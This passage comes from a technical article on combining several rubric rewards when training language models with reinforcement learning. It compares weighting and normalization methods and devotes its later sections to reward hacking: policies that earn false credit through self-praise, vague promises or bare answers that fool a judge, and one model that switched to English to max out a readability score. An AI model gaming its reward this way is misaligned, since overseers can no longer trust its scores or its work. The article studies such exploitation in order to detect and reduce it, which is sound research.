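The dependencies themselves mattered, since a graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse on HealthBench than the plain sum. But the designer may not need the formula. When Lv and colleagues wrote the same conditions into the text of each item and used a plain sum, the two models' average rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3.

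People also preferred the GEAR model's answers in 73% of the comparisons they decided. In 300 cases that people had labelled, GEAR reduced the average undeserved credit from 0.082 to 0.010 and kept 65% of the deserved credit, while hard gates kept only 23%. But GEAR can't represent two measures as acceptable alternatives, because it can only lower an item's credit. An audit found that 92% of 180 sampled links were valid, but it didn't check how many links were missing.

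Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep the sum but shift its weights during training. Their concern is that a policy quickly satisfies easy criteria such as fluency, and a fixed sum goes on rewarding them while hard criteria lag behind. For each group of answers, the new weight of criterion k is proportional to

wₖ × (1 − Pₖ)²

where Pₖ is the average score on the criterion, from 0 to 1, with answers that earned more reward counting for more. A program then rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

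The paper also compares fixed sums with two rules that limit compensation. The figures are averages over six tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto gate | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
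| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The benefit came from continuing to adjust the weights. When Huang and colleagues froze the weights at their first adjusted values, the smallest model averaged 46.0 on four general tests, about the same as with equal weights. It averaged 48.6 when they kept adjusting them. The adjusted reward also led to shorter answers from the same model, 1,083 tokens instead of 1,351.

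But a criterion can score low without deserving more attention. Starting from equal weights and using the plain average scores of the four water plans, the formula would raise originality's weight from 0.25 to about 0.46, because most of the plans are conventional. Training would then push the policy hardest toward originality, the quality the council needs least. Shifting weights makes more sense among items that the designer considers equally important.

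Hard gates did worse than sums in Lv and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' experiments, but groups of criteria that must all be met did better than a sum in the ProRubric study. This is probably partly because a model trained with several groups can still earn reward for completing one of them, whereas a failed gate can cancel the whole reward. The experiments with gates also lacked a separate measure like the physicians' held-out criteria, which showed the harm that a rising coverage score had hidden. The results support not rewarding easy items on their own, but they don't justify making every important criterion a gate.

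### Limits that other gains can't offset

Zhou and colleagues argue that some requirements should hold no matter how well a response scores on other criteria. Helpfulness doesn't excuse a privacy violation, nor does reassuring the user excuse a false statement. A weighted sum lets high scores on other criteria offset such violations, so a policy under training will commit them whenever it gains enough reward elsewhere. Raising the weight on a requirement increases the gain needed to offset a violation but still allows the trade-off.

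Under a strict priority order, no gain on a lower criterion can make up for a loss on a higher one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives such an order from an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a choice worse than every safe one. This preference violates the continuity axiom, and a council that refuses to accept any risk to its drinking water violates it in the same way. The best policy is then the one with the highest probability of safety, and other rewards are used only to break ties.

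If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no single-number reward can represent this order. Each value of the first score would need its own range of rewards to cover the second score, and these ranges couldn't overlap. Every range would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible values of the first score than there are fractions, so the ranges can't all fit.

If the scores come in fixed steps, a large enough weight on the first criterion can still ensure that it always takes priority, but the second criterion has little effect on training. With steps of 0.1 and weights of 11 for side effects and 1 for effectiveness, plans C and D would have advantages of +0.65 and +0.73, so the policy would learn to avoid side effects but would learn almost nothing about which harmless plan supplies more water.

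The main objection to strict priority is that a tiny gain on the first criterion outranks any gain on the second. If side effects came first, a plan that scored 0.901 on them and supplied no water would beat one that scored 0.900 and ended the shortage. Leak repairs carry a slight risk of letting dirt into the pipes, so the council would have to prefer doing nothing. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that priority orders suit only objectives that people can't trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

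Strict priority also rules out balanced plans. Plan B doesn't have the highest score on any criterion, so it can't win under any order of priority. Plan A wins if effectiveness comes first. If side effects come first, plans C and D tie, and the second criterion decides between them.

A tolerance softens the rule. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that first learn how well a policy can do on the top objective. They then maximize the second objective while keeping the first within a tolerance τ of that level:

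maximize K₂, subject to K₁ ≥ k₁ − τ

where K₁ and K₂ measure performance on the two objectives and k₁ is the level already reached on the first. If the town puts side effects first and effectiveness second, plan D wins without a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, plan B's 0.8 is close enough to the best score of 0.9, and B wins because it is more effective. Since the judge may easily be wrong by 0.1, ignoring differences of that size is sensible anyway.

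A fixed limit stays the same when a safer answer appears, while Skalse and colleagues' limit depends on the best result the policy can reach. Their approach is useful if nobody knows in advance how safe a policy can be. If an engineer can say how much pumping the stream can bear, a fixed limit is better, because a plan that protects the stream should still qualify when another plan pumps less.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of handling a risk R alongside a cost C:

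| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Minimize C, subject to R ≤ δ | Accepts risk up to δ |
| Penalty | Minimize C + λR | Accepts risk if it saves enough cost |
| Strict priority | Minimize R, then C | Accepts only the lowest possible risk |

In one example, an agent has to reach a target near an unsafe area. With a penalty or a limit above zero, the agent goes through part of the area because that path is shorter, but with strict priority or a limit of zero, it goes around.

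For the town, a minimum score makes more sense for side effects than for effectiveness. Giving residents more water doesn't restore the farms' stream, but the council could make up for a weak plan C by also repairing pipes. With a gate of 0.5 on side effects alone and half the weight on effectiveness, the four plans get rewards of 0, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.63. Only plan A then has a negative advantage. A plan for wells could still pass the gate by committing to a firm pumping limit.

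## Updating the model with several rewards

The training program can combine the judge's scores before or after comparing the answers. Ordinary GRPO adds up each answer's weighted scores before the comparison. With weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, plans A, C and D get the same total, so training discourages all three equally, even though plan A damages the stream, plan C supplies too little water and plan D is a conventional ban.

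The alternative is to normalize each criterion within the group and then add up the results:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ (sᵢₖ − mean(sₖ)) / std(sₖ)

For the water plans this gives:

| Plan | Effectiveness | Originality | Side effects | Stakeholders | Weighted sum | Advantage if summed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.39 | −1.03 | −1.71 | −1.34 | **−0.02** | −0.58 |
| B | +0.28 | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.45 | **+0.30** | +1.73 |
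| C | −1.39 | +1.59 | +0.70 | +1.34 | **−0.13** | −0.58 |
| D | −0.28 | −0.65 | +0.70 | −0.45 | **−0.15** | −0.58 |

The weighted sums are smaller overall, which a later rescaling can correct, but the tie is gone. Plan A is now close to neutral.

Normalizing first also changes the weights: within one group, the formula is still a weighted sum of the scores, but each weight is now wₖ/std(sₖ). The council gave side effects and stakeholders the same weight, but the stakeholder scores vary less, so a difference of 0.1 on stakeholders now counts 2.2 times as much as 0.1 on side effects. This is an improvement if the judge just uses a narrower range of scores for stakeholders, but a distortion if the plans really do affect people in similar ways.

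The distortion is worst when the answers' scores hardly differ. If four plans score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 on stakeholders, their normalized scores are −0.58 three times and +1.73, although the judge could easily be wrong by 0.01. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward: the less the reward varies, the noisier the update after division by the standard deviation. One safeguard is to add a constant to each standard deviation. Adding 0.1 would reduce +1.73 to +0.07.

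### When one reward dominates

Summing first has the opposite weakness, because the reward that varies most has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward k and the final advantage is

σₖ / σ

where σₖ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost nothing about the first. Normalizing each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71. It also means that the designer can change a reward's units without affecting training.

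Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the runs with summed rewards, readability rose and accuracy fell. A model based on Llama-3.2-3B eventually answered in English, which the readability program scored at 0.99 because the text contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were normalized separately in training.

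### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at Nvidia. Its full name is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, and it replaces GRPO's calculation of the advantage:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

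Step 3 keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. If the four water plans were the whole batch, this step would turn their sums into −0.11, +1.66, −0.70 and −0.85.

The main argument for GDPO is that summing the rewards before normalizing them discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of +1 whether it earns one reward or both. Before step 3, GDPO gives it +1 for one reward and +2 for both.

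But GDPO can't keep every distinction either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each earn exactly one of two rewards. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because each answer's two normalized scores are equal and opposite. The paper states that the advantages would not be zero.

GDPO does make small weights more reliable. If a group of plans differs only in originality, summing the rewards before normalizing gives the same advantages whether originality has a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. GDPO applies the weight after that division, so a criterion with a small weight has a small effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the cancellation problem in AI agents that earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Training with GRPO collapsed at every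 bonus size tested, over a tenfold range.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three kinds of task. One was tool calling, with rewards for a correct call and the right format. Another was mathematics, with rewards for a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. AIME, in the table below, is a set of difficult competition problems.

| Model and task | Measure | Untrained | Summed first | GDPO |
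|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The third task was programming, with rewards for passing tests, staying within the length limit and running without errors. Pass rates were nearly the same with both methods, but GDPO reduced the share of overlong answers by 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points and the share of programs with errors by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

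The tool-calling results, averaged over five runs, show a consistent but modest gain for GDPO. Part of it may come from the rewards' different scales. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so GDPO probably gave format more influence, which a designer could also do by raising the weight of the format reward. That explanation doesn't apply to mathematics, where both rewards were 0 or 1. On AIME, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but neither method improved on the untrained models.

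### Does GDPO hold up?

The results of later experiments disagree. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained models at Apple to describe images, an open-ended task with graded scores for correctness, completeness and language. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems with a length reward. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combined seven rewards for programming. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both mathematics and tool use at Alibaba Cloud.

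| Experiment | Untrained | Summed first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, image descriptions, 3B model | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, 7B model | 47.8 | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, programming, 7B model | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, tool use, 7B model | 47.8 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics, 4B model | 25.8 | 39.0 | 13.4 |

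Of these tasks, image description is the most similar to the town's, and there GDPO produced the better model on all three tests. In programming, the two methods performed about equally at the three smaller model sizes.

The order of normalizing and summing does not easily explain the collapse in the last row, because Jiang and colleagues also tried GDPO without the final batch step, and that version reached 38.8. The advantages in the batch already have a mean of zero, so the step only multiplies them all by the same factor. This suggests that the collapse came from the size of the updates or from some detail of the implementation. In contrast, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without the batch step.

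Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, also casts doubt on the argument about lost information. It normalizes each criterion but then gives more weight to criteria with a larger spread. These two operations cancel out, leaving the ordinary weighted sum minus its mean, divided by Σ wₖ std(sₖ). Plans A, C and D would tie again, at −0.09, with plan B at +0.28. The advantages are small because the criteria conflict. DVAO still scored 42.2 on the mathematics tests, the best result for that model among the methods that also rewarded length.

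Hu and colleagues' method also keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor, using the correlations between the rewards. It beat GDPO at all four model sizes, by 1.0 to 2.6 points on average. If the ties were the main problem with GRPO, methods that keep them shouldn't do better than GDPO. However, each method did best in its own developers' experiments. When Wang and colleagues ran DVAO, it scored 40.0, below GDPO's 42.6.

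*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that four attempts at per-reward normalization failed to beat a single gated reward. This evidence is weak because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

For the town, separate normalization is optional. All four scores run from 0 to 1, so the designer can look at their spreads and adjust the weights by hand. The method is more useful when the rewards come in different units, such as litres of water and a judge's rating.

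### Criteria that improve too early

In Liu and colleagues' math runs, the models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. Writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

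Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this condition raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before this training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With summed rewards, the same condition raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were too long.

Separate normalization can keep an almost finished criterion influential. If seven of eight answers meet the length limit, the eighth gets −2.65 on that criterion, however good it is otherwise. Wang and colleagues therefore use a discount like the one in Huang and colleagues' Focal Reward, but apply it to the normalized scores:

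new weight = wₖ (1 − pₖ)^γ

Here pₖ is the batch's average score on criterion k, and γ sets the strength of the discount. Suppose an answer is 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average on length and 1 below it on correctness, and both criteria have a weight of 1. Without the discount, its total is +0.5, so training reinforces it. If the batch's average score is 0.9 on length and 0.5 on correctness, a discount with γ = 0.75 changes the total to −0.33.

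With this discount, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 on four mathematics tests, compared with 42.6 for GDPO. It was the only trained version to beat the untrained model, which averaged 47.8, and its answers were 856 tokens long, down from 2,212. Part of its advantage over GDPO may come from relaxing the length reward, because GDPO's answers averaged only 487 tokens.

Focal Reward gives some evidence from open-ended tasks. On criteria where the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored below 5 out of 10, the average score rose from 3.2 to 5.2 with fixed weights and to 5.7 with shifting weights. On the easiest criteria, both methods scored about 9.5.

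If plans average 0.95 on the groundwater limit, a γ of 0.75 cuts that criterion's weight to about a tenth. The designer should therefore exempt safety limits from the discount.

### What companies have published about their weights

Company researchers ran several of these experiments. Those at Nvidia gave all rewards equal weight except when testing priorities. Those at Alibaba Cloud started with equal weights and also tried accuracy weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Those at Apple used equal weights when testing the parts of their method. All of them trained openly available models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the companies mix rewards for their commercial models.

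Liu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3.2, a large commercial model, leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In their own tool-calling runs, leaving out this step produced a model that never used the right format.

### Training for several compromises at once

All the methods so far reduce the scores to one number per answer. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, keep the scores as a list, or vector, and reward a set of answers for covering different compromises:

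1. The policy writes several answers in a row, three in the experiments, and can see the earlier ones while writing the next.
2. A scorer gives each answer a separate score on every criterion.
3. The program draws many random sets of weights.
4. For each set of weights, it takes the weighted sum of the best answer.
5. The average of these sums is the reward for the whole set, and GRPO compares it with the rewards of other sets.

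In symbols, the reward for a set S is

R(S) = average over w of max (w · s), taken over the answers in S

Suppose the program draws only two sets of weights, one with all the weight on effectiveness and the other with all of it on originality. Plans A and C together earn (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. Two copies of plan B earn (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Repeating a plan adds nothing, so the policy can earn more by making the plans differ in ways that affect the scores.

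Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured the highest reward among 30 answers, using the same fixed weights that ordinary GRPO had trained on. On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, their method reached 0.832 and GRPO 0.728. A method that uses fixed weights but trains directly for the best of several answers reached 0.802. In a maze with conflicting goals, their method scored 0.593 and GRPO 0.432. The untrained model scored higher than both, at 0.714, because its 30 attempts were varied enough to include good ones.

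The method is less suitable when a user wants one answer. On a programming test, GRPO did better with a single attempt. The new method also gave no benefit when five scores from a model of human preferences nearly always agreed. Because it uses weighted sums, it does not require a balanced answer that no set of weights would rank first. The whole set shares one advantage, so training can also reinforce a poor plan that appears alongside two good ones.

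The criteria for the water plans do conflict, since effectiveness has a correlation of about −0.86 with each of the other three. A model trained this way could give the council three plans with different strengths, and the council could choose one without first agreeing on exact weights.

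## Detecting and reducing exploitation of the score

These training methods make a policy better at earning reward, but its answers improve only as far as the reward reflects their quality. A policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted.

A system can exploit the score when the judge gives credit for something that isn't in the answer. For example, the judge might mark the limit on pumping as met because a plan says that the town "will protect the stream". Exploitation can also happen when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. A plan could meet all eight items in the town's rubric and still irrigate salad crops with untested wastewater. A better judge would catch the empty promise about the stream but still give the wastewater plan full marks.

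Two comparisons help distinguish errors by the training judge from gaps in the rubric. If a stronger judge applies the same rubric to the same answers and gives lower scores, the problem is probably the training judge. If strong judges prefer the trained model's answers when they use the rubric but not when they judge without it, the rubric is probably incomplete.

### A weak judge and a strong one

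Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO and rubrics from RubricHub to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference, scoring answers but never supplying rewards. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on about 92% in both fields.

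Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

A credit is new if the training judge gives it now but did not give it at the previous check. If ten criteria of equal weight gain credit between two checks and the panel rejects four of them, the rate of false new credits is 40%. Counting only new credits leaves out what the model could already do, so the rate reflects what training is currently teaching it. The estimate is conservative because a credit counts as false only if every model on the panel rejects it.

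| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's score for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from its definition, because once real progress slows, the judge's random errors make up more of the new credits. But the model also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, where its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

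Training a more capable policy didn't reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters under the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

They also compared the judges with human experts, using about 3,200 labels in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the strong judge scored about 80, the panel's members between 79 and 81, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A difference of four to six points in agreement accompanied a very large difference in exploitation. The panel was hardly better than the strong judge, so some of the 15% to 21% may just be disagreement between judges of similar quality.

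The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, which fall into three kinds:

| Judge's error | Share | How it might look in the water task |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The plan names a stream level to watch but doesn't say that pumping would stop |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The plan promises "responsible" pumping, and the judge assumes a limit |
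| Checking too loosely for the specific claim | 29.4% | The plan discusses household bills, and the judge marks the item on keeping them from rising as met |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, so clearer criteria should help with either judge. Judges gave credit for compound criteria that were only partly met, even though the grading prompt told them to require every part. Splitting such a criterion is therefore safer than adding an instruction. The proportions are approximate because one language model described the errors and another sorted them.

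### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

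| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges didn't have the rubrics, but they were instructed to rate these qualities and pay special attention to false claims. They were also told to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. That instruction favours the untrained model, so the 78.4% may overstate its lead. No human readers took part in this comparison, but all three judges' ratings showed declines in correctness, conciseness and relevance.

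One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was on avoiding faults or being correct. This imbalance is easy to create, because an author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it might mislead.

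Over training, the share of credit earned on items about what to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share earned on the other items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the items about what to include tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these items an answer met, so the longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

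These are only correlations, because nobody trained a second model on rubrics with a different balance to see whether its answers would stay shorter and more accurate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar decline in its ProRubric experiments and reduced it by changing only how the items combine, so the weighted sum may contribute as much to the decline as the items do. Adding many penalties isn't an easy fix, since judges mark them less accurately.

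### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all the judge's biases or the true quality of each answer, so it is hard to say when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the experimenter plants the bias. One judge scores the answer with the rubric. Another looks only for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

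reward = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, so a mediocre answer that praised itself could earn as much as an excellent one that didn't.

They define exploitation as starting when the reward exceeds the clean score by a set amount and a set share of the high-scoring answers has the feature. They tried 12 pairs of these thresholds and used the most common starting step.

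Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions, with four biases for each. Exploitation began in six of the eight runs:

| Task | What the planted bias rewards | Starting step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
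| Medicine | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. If one in five good answers contains self-praise (odds of 0.25) and one in three poor answers does (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 0.5.

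In both tasks, the policy found the biases in order of their odds ratios, highest first. A plausible explanation is that training for quality reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, and works against a feature that occurs mostly in poor answers. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because with three biases per task, this order would occur in both tasks by chance about once in 36 times.

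How fast a bias spread after that seemed to depend on how hard the feature was to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the rigid format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The rigid format spread much more slowly than the other features. A larger bonus made little difference. The share of high-scoring answers with the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

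Self-praise was the last bias to take hold in both tasks, so a run that looks normal for 400 steps can still go badly wrong. Self-praise also did the most damage. The medical model trained with this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of a judge's existing weaknesses a policy will exploit first. They take two measurements before training and combine them:

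exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The patterns were 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket or just the words "Thought process:", which some judges mark as correct. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three false rewards per step. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

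Before these runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on data that contained such patterns, because the original policy had produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation. The policy was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems all had whole-number answers.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When few honest answers succeed, a trick may be the only rewarded answer in its GRPO group, so an accepted trick got about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it got on easy ones. A strict gate could create the same danger in the water task. If one plan in a group of eight passes the gate by fooling the judge and the other seven get zero, that plan's advantage is about 2.6.

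The designer can use exposure to decide what to fix first. Suppose 30% of the policy's plans contain a vague promise to protect the stream, and the judge credits it as a pumping limit 40% of the time. That produces 12 false credits per 100 plans. A sentence claiming that the plan meets every criterion might fool the judge 90% of the time, but if only 1% of plans contain it, it produces fewer than one false credit per 100 plans, so the vague promise is more urgent to fix.

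### What three remedies change

Keeping the rubric secret offers little protection against exploitation. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve a prompt for writing poems using only a judge's scores. Limited to 1,000 scores, far fewer than a policy gets in training, one agent closed 91% of the gap between a prompt with no guidance and one that contained the rubric.

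More promising remedies change the judge, the choice of criteria at each step, or the criteria themselves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out random criteria during training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write bad answers that satisfy a rubric, then use them to repair it before training.

| Remedy | What changes | Main result | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
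| Stronger judge | How accurately the judge applies the criteria | False share of new medical credits stays at 15–21% instead of reaching 65% | A more expensive judge at every step |
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count at each step | Late in training, quality is up to 3 points higher in medicine and 7 in science | Almost none |
| RubricArmor | What the criteria ask for | The rubrics pick the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival | Several rounds of model calls per rubric, before training |

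**A stronger judge** is the first choice if the problem is false credit, and it need not be huge. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on more than 90% of criteria, almost as often as the 120-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-30B-A3B, though larger than GPT-OSS-20B, gave false credit on 37% of medical criteria. A stronger judge helps less if the rubric is incomplete. In medicine, a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, but answers were still worse than before training.

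**Rubric Dropout** removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and keeps at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score whenever that criterion is missing. All the answers to a prompt must be scored on the same reduced rubric, or their scores wouldn't be comparable.

In expectation, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies an answer's lead over its group by 1 − f, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly cancels that. What remains is noise. If each criterion drops out independently, the variance of the lead is

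f(1 − f) Σ wₖ² dₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and dₖ is how far the answer is above or below the group's average on it. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The signal is less reliable for an answer that depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as a motivation for the method, not as a proven explanation of its effect.

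They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
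|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The 8-billion-parameter science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, about ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires a second judge. Almost every setting had only one training run, so small differences in the table may be noise.

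Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are similar, because one can still reward a trick when the other is dropped. If two criteria measure the same thing, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. A version that drops similar criteria together raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed was worse still, scoring 27.0 in medicine, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

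The medical training rubrics had about 30 criteria on average, whereas the town's rubric has eight. If the program dropped four criteria at random, both of those on side effects would be missing about 21% of the time, and the training score would then not account for damage to the stream. The designer should exempt the pumping limit from dropout.

**RubricArmor** looks for gaps in the rubric before the policy can find them:

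1. A model writes a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker model writes a poor answer designed to meet every criterion, and names its defect.
3. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks. A separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to detect the defect.
5. The program accepts the revision if the poor answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer model approves the new criteria.

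The loop runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. For the town, the attacker might write a plan that irrigates salad crops with untested wastewater. The repair would add an item requiring the water to meet the standard for irrigating food crops.

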